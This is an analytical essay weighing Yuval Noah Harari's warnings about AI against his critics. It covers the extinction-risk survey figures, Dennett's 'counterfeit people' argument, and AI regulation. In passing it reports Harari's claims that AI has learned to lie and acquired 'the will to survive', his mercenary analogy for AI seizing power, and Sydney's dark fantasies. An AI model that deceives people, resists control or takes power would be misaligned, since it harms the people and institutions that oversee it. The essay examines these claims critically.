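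In the Spanish translation, *La década de 2030 según Harari* (2026), Žižek discusses Harari's claim that AI blurs the line between reality and fiction. He points out that people have never perceived the world directly. The brain makes a best guess and the senses correct it, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls a "controlled hallucination". In Žižek's view, consciously planned technological manipulation now increasingly produces that guess. Harari and his co-authors had warned of living inside the hallucinations of a non-human intelligence, but if someone plans the manipulation, the hallucinations are not entirely non-human.

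### How alien is it?

Harari told Gardels that he reads "AI" as "alien intelligence" because it processes information and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans. This is a reasonable description of how the technology works. Jones and colleagues also stress that the patterns inside a language model are extremely hard for people to interpret.

A language model's writing is much less alien. Several commentators noticed that Sydney's dark fantasies closely resembled decades of science fiction about computers. Jones and colleagues see a chatbot as drawing on a repertoire it shares with its users, which makes conversation with it possible. Harari's argument also depends on this familiarity, since a truly alien speaker would be bad at intimacy.

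### Knives, coffee machines and mercenaries

At Davos, Harari said that a knife is a tool because its owner decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, whereas AI is a knife that "can decide by itself". He uses "agent" to mean something that learns, changes and makes decisions on its own. In the Tanner Lecture, he said that an ordinary coffee machine is a tool because it follows its program, but one that learned its user's tastes and acted on them would be an agent.

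That is a low standard, and many programs meet it. But Harari also compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who, in the traditional story, came to Britain to fight for its king, then acted in their own interests and took the country for themselves. He therefore uses "agent" to cover both remembering someone's coffee order and conquering a country, which are very different abilities.

Harari's evidence supports the modest meaning of "agent" better than the ambitious one. In the Tanner Lecture, as Video Highlight summarised it, he pointed to chess programs, which have developed strategies that people struggle to understand. Unlike a knife, such a program chooses its own moves and can surprise the people who built it, but its programmers decided that it should try to win.

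The mercenaries to whom Harari compared AI wanted something for themselves. At Davos, he said the last four years had shown that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive", but he gave no example. He argued from evolution that whatever wants to survive learns to lie, and said AI already has. But lying doesn't show a will to survive, since a program can produce false statements without wanting anything.

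A harder case is the Israeli military's use of AI to find targets in Gaza, which Harari discussed with Gardels. He had heard two accounts. In one, the AI selected buildings and people, and the army attacked them with very little human checking. In the other, the AI flagged a building nobody had suspected, and analysts reviewed the evidence before anyone bombed it. Harari did not know which to believe and thought practice had probably varied during the war.

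The software could be identical in both accounts, which differ in how much of the decision the officers handed over to it. Nobody can therefore tell whether the AI "decided" by looking only at the AI. This fits Harari's argument about bureaucracy better than it fits his knife comparison, because the army's procedures gave the AI the power to decide.

### The companies behind the machine

Critics often object that words like "alien" and "agent" hide the people who hand decisions over to AI, above all the companies that build it and decide where to use it. *Harari ve Suleyman'ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi* (Kalaycı, 2026) makes a Marxist version of this objection. It places Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in the same ideological camp, where bourgeois history-writing meets monopoly capital.

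Harari does talk about the companies. In an interview published in Slovene as Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), he explained why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. He told the same journalist in a Spanish interview, *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia* (Abe, 2026), that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to big technology companies. At Davos he compared AIs to immigrants who would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States.

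The objection still has force, because Harari often leaves out the companies when he explains what went wrong. He told Gardels that nobody instructed social media algorithms to spread hatred, and that they discovered by themselves that hatred keeps people online. But the companies had designed the algorithms to maximise the time people spent on their sites, so that they could sell more advertising. Calling the algorithm an agent explains why the result surprised its makers, but not why they chose that goal.

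His Davos talk also describes two dangers without quite separating them. One is that AI will stay under a foreign corporation's control and give it more power. The other is that AI will behave like the Anglo-Saxons and take power from the corporation. Competition law and legal liability might help with the first danger but would do little about the second.

### Does the alarm help the companies?

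Some critics, including Bender and Hanna, go further and argue that fearful language advertises AI. In their view, predictions of doom promote AI as well as predictions of paradise do, because both make the product sound immensely powerful. A customer who hears that AI has hacked civilisation may well conclude that it can handle routine business tasks such as invoicing. This argument is plausible, but establishing it would require evidence that such warnings raise sales or investment. Harari's proposals also count against it, since they would require companies to delay their products and pay for safety tests.

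Other writers doubt that warnings on this scale are useful. The historian Daniel Immerwahr reviewed *Nexus*, Harari's 2024 history of information networks, for The Atlantic in *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision*. He likened Harari to Silicon Valley's ideal chatbot, one that raids libraries and "boils all of history down to bullet points". He found the warning about AI alarming and asked whether it helps anyone avoid the danger.

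The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* raises a similar doubt about grand predictions of AI, arguing that they are more likely to mislead clever people than to guide public action. The political scientist Henry Farrell lectured on AI as a social technology at Oxford in May 2026. The Blavatnik School of Government (2026) billed his lecture as an alternative both to calling AI a normal technology, like electricity, and to expecting machine agents to replace humanity. A social technology, in Farrell's sense, organises people and knowledge, as markets and bureaucracies do. This is quite close to what Harari said in Milan, except that Farrell's account does not treat AI as alien.

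AI-ethics critics also say that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, such as biased software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

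This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can only worry about a fixed amount. It applies only roughly to Harari's warning, which covers damage he thinks social media has already done as well as future disasters. It also leaves out legislators, the group critics have most reason to worry about. Survey participants can be concerned about every risk at once, but legislators with time for only one AI bill have to choose which risks to address.

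## How the warning spread and who took it up

Publications in Israel, South Africa and Poland reprinted or excerpted Harari's Economist essay, and all of them kept its boldest claim, that AI has hacked civilisation's operating system, in the headline. The Economist's headline attributed the claim to Harari with the words "argues that". Ynet dropped those words but labelled the piece as opinion. The South African Sunday Times ran it on 11 June 2023 as *Watch out humans — AI has hacked the operating system of civilisation* (Harari, 2023). Three weeks later the Polish business journal WBJ attributed the claim by putting it in quotation marks, in *‘AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization’: Yuval Noah Harari* (2023).

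The editors took the headline's tense from Harari, but he had described the consequences as possibilities, warning that AI "might destroy our civilization" and that people might end up trapped behind illusions "if we are not careful". Someone who saw only the headline could easily think the damage had already happened.

Reports of his Davos talk in January 2026 dropped a different kind of condition. Harari predicted that AI would take over anything made of words, then said, according to Tubescript's transcript, "If laws are made of words, then AI will take over the legal system." The "if" matters because critics dispute that laws are made of words, and Harari partly conceded the point in the same talk. The Christian Post's *Historian warns AI will take over religion, law* (2026) left the condition out. All Israel News' *Bestselling Israeli author Harari warns AI will become Scripture’s new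 master* quoted his "if" but still credited him with "certainty" that AI would become the authority over all the world's religions. Harari is partly to blame, since he had just made the general prediction without any condition.

*Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026), published by the policy group Boston Global Forum, makes a more careful claim. It says that if AI becomes better than humans at producing narratives and arguments, it can "begin to reshape" the operating system of social life. This is much easier to defend than the claim that AI has hacked that system.

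### Half of 700 researchers

The figure that critics checked most closely was a survey result about the risk of human extinction, which had little to do with language. Harari, Harris and Raskin opened their New York Times essay by asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone. They then cited a 2022 survey of over 700 researchers, half of whom, they wrote, had put the chance of human extinction from AI, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more.

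Lohre, who called himself "a big fan" of Harari, reposted the essay's opening comparison in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*. According to the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Harris illustrated the figure on Twitter with a picture of a crashed plane and the words "EVERYONE DIES". This version of the claim kept the risk of death but left out the loss of human power.

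The number came from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. To keep the survey short, the group gave each person a random selection of the questions, which meant that far fewer than 700 people answered the ones about extinction. The table also includes the larger survey of October 2023 that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

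| Outcome | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Share giving 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run result, such as extinction, if machines come to outdo humans at every task | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from advances in AI | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 47% |
| Extinction or similar because humans fail to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from advances in AI within 100 years | Not asked | – | 655 | 41% |

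The essay's "half" matches the 2022 survey question about failing to control AI. That question had a higher median than the broader one about extinction from AI in general, which would be inconsistent if the same people had answered both, since a broader risk can't be less likely than one of its parts. Katja Grace, who led the survey, called the result weird in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) and suggested that different people answering each question might explain it. So Harari and his co-authors used the higher of the two results and presented it as the view of half of all 700 respondents.

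The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin checked the figure that spring. Mitchell pointed out that only 81 people had given an estimate of 10% or higher. Weiss-Blatt, who quoted her, called the claim false and asked The New York Times for a correction. She also objected that AI Impacts was funded by organisations already worried about AI catastrophe.

The essay did misdescribe the survey, but the figure of 81 makes the finding look weaker than it was. AI Impacts chose at random which respondents saw the question, so the small group makes the result less precise but does not bias it. With 162 answers, a true share of one half could appear as anything from about 42% to 58%. A similar question about "extremely bad" outcomes drew 559 answers; 48% of respondents, or roughly 270, put the risk at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at zero.

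A low response rate is a more serious problem, because worried researchers may have been keener to take part. In October 2025 Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly using the 2023 survey. That survey's invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result did not come from researchers who were already worried. Grace conceded that researchers' predictions vary with the wording of the question, and that some respondents may have been thinking of disasters other than extinction.

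In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers responded, 15% of those invited. The median estimates were again 5% or 10%, but the share who gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because several questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outdo humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part, but said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone.

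### The trouble with the aeroplane

These criticisms weaken the aeroplane comparison more than the survey itself. Engineers who warn about a plane have tested its parts and can study earlier crashes. The researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built, and they were not asked to justify their guesses. Dietterich doubted that most of them were "performing a careful risk analysis". They had also qualified for the survey by publishing a paper, which is not the same as building an AI system.

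Their answers may also be less stable than an engineer's. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by other researchers in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace points out that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and that AI researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. Still, an estimate that could fall so far because of the examples and answer format is a poor basis for deciding whether to accept a risk.

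The comparison holds in one respect, because passengers who heard such a warning would want someone to inspect the plane even if the engineers could not justify the exact number. Grace similarly defends the survey as a reason to investigate.

By 2026 some of the warnings were coming from people inside AI companies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10%. He added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, under human control. Hubinger is much more closely involved in building AI than a typical survey respondent, though he too was judging a system that did not yet exist.

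None of these numbers tests the operating-system claim. Someone could think extinction very unlikely and still believe that chatbots will ruin democratic debate, or the reverse. The 2023 survey came too late for the essay but included a more relevant question. Of 1,345 researchers, 79% thought that large-scale manipulation of public opinion by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Their answers don't separate how likely they think the manipulation is from how bad they think it would be, but they do concern the danger Harari was describing.

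### Dennett's counterfeit people

In May 2023 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett took up Harari's warning in an essay for The Atlantic on "counterfeit people". AI now lets anyone make fake people who can pass for real online, and Dennett compared this to counterfeiting money, which societies have always punished severely because trade depends on people trusting their coins and notes. If citizens can no longer tell whom they are talking to, he argued, they lose the trust that lets them reason together, and whoever controls the fakes can distract and frighten them into giving up their freedom. He wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on, and to hold companies strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence or bad intent.

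Dennett gave a psychological reason why fake intimacy should work, which Harari's essays lacked. He had long argued that people predict one another's behaviour by assuming beliefs, desires and some good sense, which he called the "intentional stance". People take the same stance towards anything that talks sensibly, and Dennett thought this "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". That fits Lemoine's case and adds to the doubts about how much a disclosure rule can achieve. Dennett's comparison with money applies best to online arguments, where people may not know that the crowd is fake.

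The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who had commented on a draft of the essay, took the danger seriously but disputed much of the reasoning. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023), he argued that forged money mainly hurt the ruler, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes and pay his bills. Forgeries sometimes helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce. Once power passed to parliaments, they abolished the death penalty for counterfeiting, and society survived. This history weakens Dennett's case for severe penalties more than his case for a ban, since forging money is still a crime almost everywhere.

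Schliesser also thought that Dennett asked too much of democracy when he wrote that it depends on the informed consent of the governed. Schliesser replied that no large society has ever had a fully informed public, and that parties, the press, interest groups and officials make up for what voters don't know. Many important acts, including votes in parliament, still happen in person. This fairly answers the idea that fake people would end democracy outright, but it is less reassuring if AI gets into those institutions too, as Harari has since argued it will.

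His main worry was that governments would overreact. The obvious way for a website to keep out fake people is to make everyone prove their identity, and a government frightened enough of impostors could build a surveillance system that did more harm than they did. Neither Dennett's essay nor Harari's addresses this risk. A rule that only honest companies obey would not remove bots run by dishonest operators, and catching those bots may require human users to prove their identity.

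Schliesser doubted that either essay had changed the public debate much. He thought warnings of extinction had drawn attention away from both, because those warnings were scarier and had richer backers. If he was right, Harari had contributed to this, since the aeroplane comparison he signed in March helped spread the fear of extinction.

### Bengio's support

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, was much more receptive to Harari's warnings than LeCun was. In March 2023 Bengio and Harari signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May 2024 they and 23 others published the paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in Science.

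The paper lists mass manipulation among the dangers of advanced AI, but it focuses on the risk that people will lose control of systems that pursue goals on their own. Its argument does not depend on Harari's claim that language is civilisation's operating system. The co-authors wanted developers to have to show that their systems are safe, and governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable models. Bengio's support therefore strengthens Harari's case for regulation more than his account of how culture works.

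### A drug regulator for AI

In Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Pierre Lemieux called Harari's essay more sophisticated than "the usual Luddite scare" but, unlike Harari, considered state control of AI the greater danger.

Harari asked for a regulator like the one for drugs, not for the state to run AI. Such an agency could use experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues to measure how far a new chatbot shifts people's opinions. It would then have to decide how much persuasion is too much, and on which subjects. Those decisions would give the government some power over what chatbots may tell voters, which is a good reason to take Lemieux's objection seriously. The objection is weaker against tests for other dangers, such as help with building weapons, where the regulator would not have to judge political speech.

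The European Union's AI Act is much less strict than Harari's proposal. It requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. But the companies do much of the testing themselves and, unlike drug companies, do not need a regulator's approval before each release.

### The duty to disclose

Harari's disclosure rule has come closer to being law, though he was not the first to propose it. Since 2019 California has banned the use of bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Commission included a disclosure duty in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the Economist essay. That duty, now in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious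 to a reasonably observant person.

By July 2023 Harari too was comparing fake people to fake money, and *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'* (Mollman, 2023) reported his call to imprison executives who let bots pass as humans. The AI Act sets a much milder penalty for companies that break Article 50, a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

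The European rule also has more exceptions than Harari's. Article 50 generally requires publishers to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but not if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Harari ended the Economist essay with a joke: "This text has been generated by a human. Or has it?" A European newspaper that met Article 50's two conditions could lawfully print an essay like his, written entirely by AI, without telling its readers.
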